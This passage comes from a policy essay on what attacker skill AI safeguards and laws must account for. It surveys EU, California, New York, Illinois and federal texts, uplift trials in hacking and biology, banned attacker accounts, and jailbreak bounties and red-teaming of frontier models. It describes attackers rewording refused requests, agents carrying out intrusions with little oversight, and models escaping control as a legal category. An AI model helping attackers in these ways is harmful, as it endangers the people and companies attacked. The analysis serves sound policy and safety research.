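The code is much more specific about people who might steal a model. A signatory must write a "Security Goal" that names the threat actors its security should keep out. These must include insiders and "non-state external threats". The glossary defines the latter as roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They start with major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the target. The signatory must also plan for any other attackers it expects, and for a very capable model these could well include states.

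Outsiders can misuse a hosted model without stealing it. The same ten professionals could buy a subscription and spend their €1 million looking for a jailbreak, and the code does not specify whether the model's safeguards must withstand that effort.

A higher level for theft is justified because a thief who copies a model's parameters can permanently remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot get the copy back. A jailbreak of a hosted model is easier to undo. The security rules stop applying once a developer makes the parameters public, and they do not cover a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download.

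Still, the glossary shows that a legal text can define an attacker without much trouble. It specifies ten people, several months and €1 million, so a developer can plan for that attacker and a regulator can check whether it did.

### How "sophisticated actors" dropped out of American bills

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed a broader duty than the one American legislators have since enacted. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to stop those models from causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", such as a biological attack with mass casualties. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Negligence law already uses the standard of reasonable care, so how skilled an attacker developers had to foresee would have depended on the kind of weighing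 that Hand described.

One clause did refer to skill, requiring cybersecurity protections that took account of "advanced persistent threats" and other sophisticated actors. "Advanced persistent threat" usually refers to state hacking groups, and a draft from the California Legislature defined it as "an adversary with sophisticated levels of expertise and significant resources". The clause mainly concerned people who might break in and take or alter a model, but it also covered misuse.

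The blog post *A Major Flaw in SP1047 re APTs and Sophisticated Threat Actors* called this clause the bill's "single biggest flaw". Intelligence services have broken into companies that spend heavily on security, so a clause that names such attackers without limiting their time or money could seem to developers to require the impossible. The words "reasonable" and "appropriate" would probably have protected developers from that reading, but only after someone had argued the point in court.

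Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His main objection was that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them, so the veto did not settle whether developers should be responsible for what sophisticated attackers do with their models.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, proposed similar rules a year later. It would have barred a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damages. It would also have required developers to describe protections that would reduce the risk of misuse, "including by sophisticated actors".

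The 2025 text would also count harm by "an intervening human actor" against a developer, but only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the actor's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities, and reasonable design, security or safety measures could have prevented or mitigated the harm.

That rule would have distinguished fairly well between the two attackers described at the start, if their attacks had done enough damage to qualify. Someone lying about being on a red team is a probable consequence of releasing a coding agent, and a developer can easily test for it. A successful six-month effort by specialists is possible but improbable, and reasonable measures might not have stopped it. Once the specialists published their jailbreak, however, copying by amateurs would also become a probable consequence.

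The legislature then rewrote the law. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended Act focuses on transparency and reporting instead of restricting releases. The replacement text (New York State Senate, 2026) omits the ban on unreasonable risk, the reference to sophisticated actors and the rule on intervening humans. It keeps a clause that lets a developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

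### What the state laws now cover

New York took its new wording largely from California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The statute, which the legal archive AGORA reproduces in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things in that incident:

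- provided "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- escaped the control of its developer or user

"Expert-level" describes the assistance, not the attacker. A model that explains how to make a nerve agent may give the same expert-level help to a student and to a chemistry professor. The recipient's expertise matters only indirectly, because the model has to contribute materially to the harm, and the professor may not have needed its help.

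The definition also excludes information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". Under this statute, a developer can therefore argue that an attacker could have found the information in a textbook, but not that the attacker would have used someone else's model.

Under this definition, the statute may cover less skilled hackers but not more dangerous ones. An expert who closely directs an AI agent through every step of an attack on a power grid is supervising it, so the attack seems to fall outside the definition. The same attack probably falls within it if an amateur gives the agent one vague order and leaves it unsupervised. The drafters were probably thinking of agents that act by themselves.

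The man who breached 14 companies might not meet the definition either. He kept rewording his requests when they failed, which is a form of intervention, and nobody has reported damage near $1 billion. For nearly all crimes the size of his, victims would have to rely on negligence and product liability law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

SB 53 requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it identifies dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, and reviews whether they are adequate before release. It does not prohibit the release of a dangerous model. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, such as a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or a failure to follow the framework. The legislature also declared in the statute's opening findings that safety depends partly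 on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but no penalty attaches to this declaration.

A developer can therefore choose which attackers to plan for. If its framework promises that the safeguards will withstand skilled criminals, and an amateur defeats them with an obvious lie, the attorney general can enforce that promise. If the framework promises only "appropriate" safeguards, it is much harder to show that the developer broke its promise. A cautious lawyer would recommend the second wording, so the law gives developers a reason to be vague about which attackers their safeguards can withstand, which is what outsiders would most like to know.

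New York's amended Act uses the same definition of catastrophic risk and takes effect on January 1, 2027. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the 2025 text. Victims cannot sue under the Act itself. New York does require developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in their frameworks, which may make it a little harder for them to be vague. A new office in the state's financial regulator will administer the law and can write rules to implement it.

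Illinois followed the same model with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 7, 2026. The law borrows many of its core obligations from the other two states, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes its definition of catastrophic risk as "virtually identical" to theirs. Illinois adds outside audits from 2028, but an auditor who checks a developer against the developer's own framework can hold it only to the level of attacker that the developer chose.

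### Proposals in Congress

In September 2026, senators were negotiating a federal AI bill with an actual duty of care. *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) summarised the terms from a Reuters report based on unnamed Senate aides and others close to the talks. The bill would override state AI laws and require companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge that decision in federal court.

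The three senators leading the talks were John Thune, the majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. They had not published a text by mid-September, and the reported terms don't mention attackers' skill. Thune was still working on an AI bill in early October.

The final wording would matter a lot. A duty to design "with the goal" of preventing catastrophe could cover attacks by anyone, including states, because a catastrophe is equally bad whoever causes it. But a company could claim to have had that goal even if it did fairly little to achieve it. A court would probably ask whether the company's efforts were reasonable, as in an ordinary negligence case.

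Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not part of those talks and released her own framework on October 7. According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would set standards with "proportionate safeguards" and update them as risks change. The government and outside groups would test models continuously. A committee aide suggested that tests involving biological or nuclear weapons might need national-security expertise, while outside testers could check whether agents deceive their operators. Cantwell has not yet turned the framework into a bill, and the aide said the penalties were undecided.

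### Bills that treat AI as a product

Other proposals would let victims sue under product-liability law without having to prove that a model is a product. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced one such bill, the AI LEAD Act, in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products under federal law and allow claims for defective design.

Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for state legislatures from the Future of Life Institute, lists factors that a court should consider when deciding whether an AI model is defective. One is whether the model's safeguards are "reasonably robust against foreseeable circumvention", including jailbreaks. The bill does not specify whose circumvention a developer should foresee, so courts would face the same difficulties with "foreseeable" that they have in negligence cases.

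But the court should also consider whether the developer had its model attacked by testers with "sufficient independence, expertise, time, and access" to find foreseeable failures. On one reading, a jailbreak is foreseeable if a competent red team with a sensible amount of time would have found it. The amateur's story would clearly count as foreseeable, and the specialists' jailbreak probably would not unless "sufficient" time meant close to six months. This test is more practical than asking what a developer could have imagined, though the two sides would still argue about how much time was enough.

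Tsalidis's model bill would also change the liability of open-weight developers. In the New York case about the hole in the safety gate, the manufacturer was not liable for a foreseeable alteration. Under the bill, a developer can escape liability when somebody substantially alters its model, but not if it knew or should have known that the release would enable the change. People routinely retrain open-weight models to remove their refusals, so a developer could rarely claim that it couldn't have foreseen this. The skill needed for the retraining would matter only as evidence of whether the developer should have expected it.

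The table compares the main texts. The two that mentioned sophisticated actors in connection with misuse never took full effect in that form.

| Text | Harm it covers | What the developer must do | Mention of attacker skill | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Systemic risk | Keep risk acceptable by criteria it sets and justifies | Testing must match likely misusers; an expert team is defined for theft only | European Commission |
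| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Mass casualties or comparable harm | Take reasonable care; no release at unreasonable risk | "Sophisticated actors", for cybersecurity | Attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 text | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | Use appropriate safeguards; no release at unreasonable risk | "Sophisticated actors" | Attorney general |
| California SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion | Publish a framework and follow it | None; "expert-level" describes the model's help | Attorney general |
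| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as SB 53 | Publish a detailed framework and follow it | None | Attorney general, with a new state office |
| Illinois SB 315 | Virtually the same as SB 53 | Adopt a framework; audits from 2028 | None in the shared definition | State emergency-management agency administers it, consulting the attorney general |
| Senate talks, September 2026 | Catastrophic risks | Design products with the goal of prevention | None reported | Federal government could block releases |
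| Cantwell framework | Catastrophic risks | Meet NIST standards | None reported | Undecided |
| Future of Life Institute model bill | Harm from a defective model | Make safeguards reasonably robust against foreseeable circumvention | Describes testers' expertise, not attackers' | Injured people, through the courts |

### Should a law name the level?

The drafters who left the attacker's skill level open had good reason to, because the skill needed for an attack changes faster than statutes do. A legislature that had defined an amateur hacker's abilities in 2023 would not have anticipated a man breaching 14 companies by typing "recon this". SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions of the models and developers the law covers. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation,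 criticises the law as too hard to update. The group wants a federal law that lets agencies set formal standards, together with a duty not to release models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks.

Naming a level of attacker in law could also lead developers to do no more than that level requires. If the law required safeguards to withstand skilled criminals, a developer might skip a cheap measure that would also stop expert teams. Hand's formula avoids this gap. In the earlier electricity grid example, it required even the safeguard against state teams, which a developer could have left out under a law that named only skilled criminals.

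And no single level suits every kind of harm or every way of releasing a model.

The argument for naming a level of attacker skill in the statute is that someone has to choose one anyway. A developer must decide whether to spend $3 million or $60 million on safeguards before any jury rules on the question. If the statute refers only to "unreasonable risk", an official will choose the level after the fact. The Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* made this complaint about the 2025 text, arguing that it gave the attorney general "extraordinary discretion" and left the legislature little say as safety standards evolved. If the statute refers only to a developer's own framework, as in the laws that California and New York actually adopted, the company chooses the level, which is more predictable for the company but gives little reassurance to anyone an attacker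 might hurt.

A named level of attacker skill would also let outsiders compare models. Two developers can both call their safeguards robust when one developer's stopped casual amateurs and the other's withstood a professional red team for months.

Most of the objections are to poor ways of setting the level of attacker skill. An agency could set it by regulation and revise it as attackers improve, which avoids waiting for slow legislatures. It could set different levels for biological weapons and for ordinary fraud. If the level is a minimum, a developer that meets it can still be negligent for leaving out a cheap further safeguard. Courts already treat most safety rules this way, and under the model bill, complying with a regulation does not by itself defeat a claim.

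New York may be the easiest place to start requiring developers to publish which attackers they tested against, with how many testers, for how long and at what cost. Its new office can consider additional reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency, and it could try this one without first deciding how skilled an attacker developers must foresee.

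## What does a model add for attackers of different skill?

The worked example of Hand's formula assumed that a model was responsible for 90% of the harm amateurs did with it, 40% of the harm skilled criminals did and 5% of the harm states did. Those percentages are invented, and the closest thing to real ones comes from uplift trials, in which researchers let some people use AI models for a task, limit others to ordinary tools, and compare the results. The volunteers are mostly novices, with some trained professionals, so the trials provide little evidence about state teams.

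### Hacking with a chatbot and with an agent

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a hacking trial that UK AISI commissioned from RAND, a research institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people, some of them novices and others with a technical background, attempted three simulated attacks, each a chain of steps from beginning to end. Half of them had leading models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half worked without AI.

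On the easiest chain, the models raised the share of novices who finished by 18 percentage points and the share of technical participants by 5. Most of the trial's estimates were not statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain them. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. With a model, novices who completed a challenge were 2.2 times as fast and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but these differences could also be due to chance.

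The models helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think that AI gave novices some basic skills or the motivation to continue, rather than making them better at every step. That could still matter outside a trial, because many people who might become hackers presumably give up early. The models' safeguards also hindered participants a little. Half of the people with AI access had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. Someone who knew how to avoid refusals might have gained more.

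These results were out of date almost as soon as RAND published them. In June 2026, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, solved every one of the same challenges in less than an hour, for under $20 in total. The researchers used plain prompts that showed no real knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a process hung.

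The participants in the trial had eight hours, but they used the models as chatbots, so they had to understand the advice, act on it and notice when it was wrong. An agent does most of this itself, which removes many of the points at which a novice would fail.

The retest had no comparison group and no novices. RAND's researchers wrote the prompts and inferred that anybody who could install Claude Code would get similar results. I would normally want that inference tested, but what the amateur did in the OALABS logs is more or less a test of it.

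Results from a hacking competition also suggest that AI helps weaker hackers most. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* compares 958 human teams with 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision. Overall, the teams with agents had a solve rate 3.2 times that of the human teams. Among the top 5%, the ratio fell to 1.69, and the best human team beat the best team with agents. This was a competition rather than a trial, so the two groups may have differed in ways other than their use of AI.

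### Biology on a computer

Early trials in biology found that language models helped people little. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes an OpenAI study in which 100 people worked on questions about creating biological threats. GPT-4 improved their accuracy only mildly compared with the internet alone, and the difference was not significant. A RAND exercise found no significant difference between attack plans that people wrote with and without a language model.

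Newer models had a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments and gave them computer-based problems from eight tests relevant to biosecurity. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between using AI models and using only the internet. The other 47, who could program, each worked under just one of these conditions. Participants with models could consult several, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. People had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

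The paper's main result is that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, but that number is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer rather than the chance of one. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, or about three and a half times. Novices with models still got more than four in five answers wrong.

On a test of practical virology, novices scored 28% with models and 5% without. The questions were hard for experts too, who scored 22% without models. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so I wouldn't conclude that novices with models are now better at virology than experts.

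Models made no clear difference to the novices' scores on one long virology task, which were 53% with a model and 58% without. Everyone received the key scientific paper at the start, and Zhang and colleagues suspect this removed most of what a model could have added. Model refusals and a mistake in the instructions also affected the result. If Zhang and colleagues are right about the effect of the paper, a model adds less for an attacker who already has the right document and knows it is the right one.

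Almost 90% of the participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current safeguards "hardly even mitigate" this kind of misuse. The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests, because they used language models to classify what participants had written, and a participant who met a refusal may not have mentioned it. The participants were also answering test questions, which gave a model less reason to refuse than an open request for a weapon would. Still, the result gives developers little support for claiming that their safeguards stopped ordinary people in 2025.

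The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices' lack of skill still limited the results, much as it did when RAND's participants used chatbots to hack.

### Biology in a laboratory

Answering questions about viruses is much easier than making one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices worked alone in a laboratory, four hours a day for eight weeks, on tasks resembling the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

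Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models made no detectable difference on this main measure. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

People with models seemed to do somewhat better on the smaller steps. About 69% of them learned to keep cells alive to the required standard, compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models had a higher success rate at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that a model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that models made success less likely, to 2.62.

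A trial this size could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the group with models to finish the core tasks, but so few people in either group did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), also compared an AI model with the internet as an aid for staff who had never done such work. Hong and colleagues class it among studies with ten participants or fewer, which is too few to settle the question.

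People disagreed about why the larger trial found so little. One explanation was tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people gain by working in a laboratory, which a chatbot can't easily put into words. The other was that the models weren't good enough. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models to find out why, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They work with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and did the analysis with RAND.

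A reanalysis looked at a task in which participants had to choose pieces of DNA and join them together. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the group with models as requesting the right pieces. Only 12 completed the task, so most seemed to have failed at the lab work. But many had also requested wrong pieces and then used those. Only 29 had used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of them succeeded. The models had often given bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and cope better with badly written questions.

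So repeating the trial with current models might well show more uplift. But 17 of the 29 people who had a workable plan still failed, which suggests that laboratory skill was also an obstacle.

*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, by Jia, Bostock and Mak, argues that tacit knowledge is a weak barrier. They and their colleagues at SecureBio have about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, and they think the simplest way to misuse biology requires only basic skills. This is a professional judgement, but it is supported by one result of the trial, in which more than half of the participants without models taught themselves to grow cells. However, the researchers had supplied a fully equipped laboratory, which an amateur would have to find.

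### What trained people gain

Bad advice does less damage to the plans of someone who can recognise it. Hong and colleagues suggest that this may be why AI has helped trained researchers in other studies but did little for the novices in their own. Zhang and colleagues think a plausible wrong answer may hinder a determined novice more than a refusal, because a novice who is refused knows to try something else.

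Anthropic ran a small trial with trained people, described in the system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview. PhD biologists with no experience of weapons work had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the ten who used the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview users also did significantly better than six people who had only the internet, but nobody produced a complete procedure. Even a perfect one would be difficult for an expert to carry out.

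Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to plan catastrophic attacks with the model's help. The median specialist thought it saved meaningful time, and only two of the biologists compared it to consulting a knowledgeable colleague. Several said it helped most in the areas they knew least about. One warned that this impression might be misleading, because people are also worst at noticing errors outside their own field.

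These results are compatible with the novice trials. A novice can improve enormously and still be very far from making a weapon, while a specialist may be close after improving only a little. The few suspicious cases known in biology involved trained people. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, discusses five that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which scientists had used Claude for worrying research. Five cases can't establish which kind of user is most dangerous, and a scientist's questions may be easier to recognise as worrying.

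### What banned accounts show about skill

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studies how real attackers, rather than trial volunteers, use models. It analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches what each account did to attack techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a database that security teams commonly use. It also gives each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's intent and skill, what the model could contribute, and the actual or potential damage.

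Security teams have traditionally taken a wide range of techniques as a sign of a skilled attacker. The median account in Anthropic's data used 16 techniques, which Guru and colleagues say might have indicated a mature, well-funded operation five years earlier. But the number of techniques correlated only weakly with the risk score (0.27), and technical skill correlated about as weakly with the rest of the score (0.28).

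The number of techniques an attacker uses can be a misleading measure of risk. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign received the maximum score of 100 and used 30 techniques, but several low-risk accounts used more. The group stood out because it had built software that let Claude Code carry out many stages of an attack by itself.

The stage of an attack at which the model helped was a better warning sign. Most attackers used Claude for preparation, such as writing malicious software. Only 54 of the 832 used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network, and their average score was 56, compared with 47 for all accounts. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers are taking on riskier work without becoming more skilled, although they accept that better detection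 may explain part of the rise.

This evidence has weaknesses. Anthropic could study only attackers it had caught, and it chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the most careful attackers are probably missing. Claude graded each attacker's technical skill from their prompts and use of tools, which must be difficult when an agent is doing the technical work. Guru and colleagues also explain that the score measures how concerning a case is, not whether the attack would succeed. The weak correlation therefore doesn't prove that skilled attackers do no more damage than amateurs.

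If a developer argues in court that nobody could have expected so sophisticated an attacker, a long list of the techniques used against the victim is less convincing evidence when the attacker may have got most of them from the developer's own model.

### Ladders, gates and scarce attackers

CSIS uses the image of a ladder to explain why the same model matters much more to some attackers than to others. Each harmful outcome is a gate that an attacker climbs a ladder to reach, and the rungs are whatever the attacker needs, such as expertise, money, materials and access. Every attacker starts with some rungs, and a state or a criminal organisation may already have most of them. AI can add some of the missing rungs, but an attacker who still can't reach the gate can't do the harm, no matter how many rungs the model has added.

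A model can supply nearly everything an attacker needs for hacking, because the attack takes place entirely on computers. A biological attack also requires things a model can't supply. CSIS gives the example of researchers who used AI to design viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. The work required specially adapted models, expert researchers and a good laboratory, so the technique is of little use to an amateur, but it might be the last thing needed by a laboratory that already has everything else.

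*Offense at Scale*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, is about how many people get attacked rather than who is able to attack. It argues that most organisations have unknowingly relied on "attacker scarcity". Expert attackers are rare and their time is valuable, so they choose valuable targets. A software firm with 50 employees has been fairly safe from them, even with poor defences, because it wasn't worth their time. If a model greatly reduces the expert work an attack takes, the firm loses that protection. A model can do this just by speeding up the steps that used to require a specialist, without carrying out the whole attack.

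In the Hand example, there were so few skilled criminals that they made only 200 attempts a year. If Irregular is right, the number of attempts could rise a lot without anyone learning to hack.

Both of these are arguments, not measurements. The CSIS ladder is its author's own analysis, and nobody has measured how many rungs a given model adds. Irregular refers to its own test results and describes one task, in which a model has to find a flaw in a system for checking digital signatures and then forge signatures. That is evidence of what models can do, but not of how many small firms attackers now pursue. Police allege that the Seoul ring carried out 60 break-ins in 44 days, which is the sort of activity we would expect if Irregular is right, but this is a single group.

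### Do the results carry over to real crime?

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues that a model's good performance on hacking tests does not necessarily lead to more crime, because the danger also depends on whether attackers adopt the model and how much they gain by doing so. Using this approach, the paper found that models used as hacking assistants complied with most requests but were only moderately accurate, and it rated the risk as moderate. That was in early 2025, before the agents that RAND retested.

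RAND's retest has a related weakness, because no one was actively defending the simulated systems. A real company may have staff who notice intruders and shut them out, and those staff may be using AI too. Sperisen and colleagues therefore want future tests to include active defenders.

Forecasters expect much of the effect to be lost in biology too. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked them to suppose that a future version of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift. They thought this would go with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, though a doubling would still be alarming. The estimate is a guess, and these forecasters' record is mixed. Before they learned the trial's results, experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of the people with models would finish the core tasks,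 but only 5% did.

Tests can also understate the danger. Participants in the laboratory trial weren't allowed to study at home or ask anyone for help, and a real attacker can do both for years. The trials also used models from 2025, and developers have released much more capable ones since. RAND's two hacking studies show how much newer models can matter. Within months, attacks that nearly everyone in the trial had failed to carry out cost a few dollars at most.

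For hacking, we now have evidence from real attacks as well as tests. The amateur in the OALABS logs broke into at least 14 companies, despite whatever defences they had.

### The amateur equipped with the model

A developer deciding which attackers to expect should therefore include the abilities its model would give them. If the model gives an amateur roughly a professional's ability, the developer should plan for an amateur who can do something closer to a professional's damage, even if he couldn't really hack without the model. His skill at bypassing safeguards is still an amateur's, unless he copies a shared method.

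This can change the result of Hand's formula considerably. In the invented example, the safeguard against amateurs prevented 162 break-ins a year at $50,000 each, or $8.1 million of loss. If the model let each amateur do as much damage as a skilled criminal, at $2 million a break-in, the same safeguard would prevent $324 million. That is probably too high, because an amateur who breaks in may still not know which data are valuable or how to sell them. But even a tenth of that would justify spending far more than $3 million to stop amateurs. A victim could also prove causation more easily, because the amateur would have depended on the model.

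I don't think the evidence yet supports the same conclusion for biological weapons. There, current models seem most likely to help someone who has laboratory training and equipment but lacks a particular piece of specialist knowledge. A complete novice seems much less likely to succeed. But a developer would be rash to treat the laboratory trial as proof that novices are harmless, because it was too small to rule out a doubling of their success, and some of the failures came from mistakes that newer models don't make.

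A developer can also learn a good deal about this before release. RAND already had its hacking challenges, and running a new agent on all of them cost less than $20. A developer would struggle to argue that such a test was too expensive, and after running it could hardly claim to have no idea what an amateur might do with its model.

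## Which attackers do AI developers test for, and does their practice set the legal standard?

The largest AI developers publish frameworks that explain which dangers they test for before releasing a model and what they will do if they find them. The frameworks also describe some of the people who might misuse the model. If a victim sues a developer, both sides will probably cite these frameworks, the victim to argue that the developer did less than it promised or less than its rivals do, and the developer to argue that it did what any careful company in the industry does.

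### Whom the frameworks describe

Frameworks usually set "capability thresholds", levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. We call these triggers, to avoid confusing them with the threshold of attacker skill that safeguards must withstand.

The table shows the attackers described in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Google DeepMind's row relies on the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by an industry body that all three companies belong to.

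| Company and date | Harm | Attacker described |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Known biological or chemical weapons | A "novice" with a basic relevant technical background |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | New biological weapons | An expert |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Hacking | None |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Known chemical or biological weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree |
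| Anthropic, July 2026 | New chemical or biological weapons | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Catastrophe made possible by automated research, for example on weapons or AI | Any user or team, including those backed by leading states |
| Google DeepMind, as of January 2026 | Hacking | None |

These descriptions identify whom a model might help, so they mostly concern subject skill rather than bypass skill. When OpenAI tests whether a model has reached a trigger, it uses a version that almost never refuses, so the test does not measure how hard the safeguards are to defeat. A model that reaches the trigger needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI lists resistance to jailbreaks as one way to do this, but the framework's main text does not specify whose jailbreaks the safeguards must resist.

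For new biological weapons, Anthropic's policy recommends safeguards that even well-resourced, well-staffed attackers would be unlikely to jailbreak reliably. Such attackers are roughly equivalent to an expert team. But the recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following it alone. The company itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to a wider range of dangerous uses.

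Both frameworks leave out most ordinary crime. OpenAI's covers only "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and Anthropic's covers catastrophic risks. The man who breached 14 companies falls outside both because of how little damage he did, not his level of skill. Both companies have other safeguards and policies for smaller harms, which matter more to the 14 companies than to a regulator worried about catastrophe.

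OpenAI also mentions only terrorism by "non-state actors" when it describes the risk from known weapons, and Anthropic's recommendation for such weapons covers individuals and relatively small teams.

The companies have separate rules about people who might steal a model. According to Anthropic (2026), the company amended its security standard in May 2025 to exclude sophisticated insiders and any insiders working for a state. That exclusion concerns theft, so it does not help Anthropic if a state opens an ordinary account and jailbreaks the public model.

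### What the companies tested in 2026

Developers publish reports with new models, called system cards, that describe who attacked the safeguards before release. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic ran a public bug bounty, which invites outsiders to look for weaknesses. According to SC Media, participants made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. They found two jailbreaks that worked for particular tasks, but no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works for many kinds of forbidden request. Outside red teams also found no universal jailbreak on long tasks for agents, according to The Hacker News (2026).

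A thousand hours is about what one person works in six months. The attempts averaged 36 seconds each, so many must have been brief or automated. The testing is good evidence that Fable 5 could resist amateurs, and probably many skilled individuals. It is weaker evidence about the hypothetical specialists, because five of them working full-time for six months would spend five times as long and would share what they learned.

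Anthropic also ran automated attacks on Fable 5, in exchanges of up to 400 turns. The attacking system could go back and try again whenever a safeguard blocked it. SC Media reports that 5.4% of these attacks succeeded, compared with 56.6% against the older Claude Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreaks on more realistic ones. Yet the US government restricted the model in the month of its release because of what Amazon's researchers had got it to do. A model with no known universal jailbreak can still give dangerous help with a particular task, so the researchers' result is consistent with the bounty's.

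OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests against stronger attackers. Because Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance, OpenAI considered both well-resourced hackers and smaller operations. For biology, it considered attackers ranging from "lone wolves" to state programmes, a wider range than its framework describes.

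Four private red-team companies looked for jailbreaks using a testing system that told them which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request, information ordinary users don't get. They found none that met OpenAI's criteria, which include how much forbidden help a jailbreak unlocks and how much it weakens the model's abilities. OpenAI did not publish how many hours the companies spent, so outsiders cannot tell whether they tried as hard as an expert team would.

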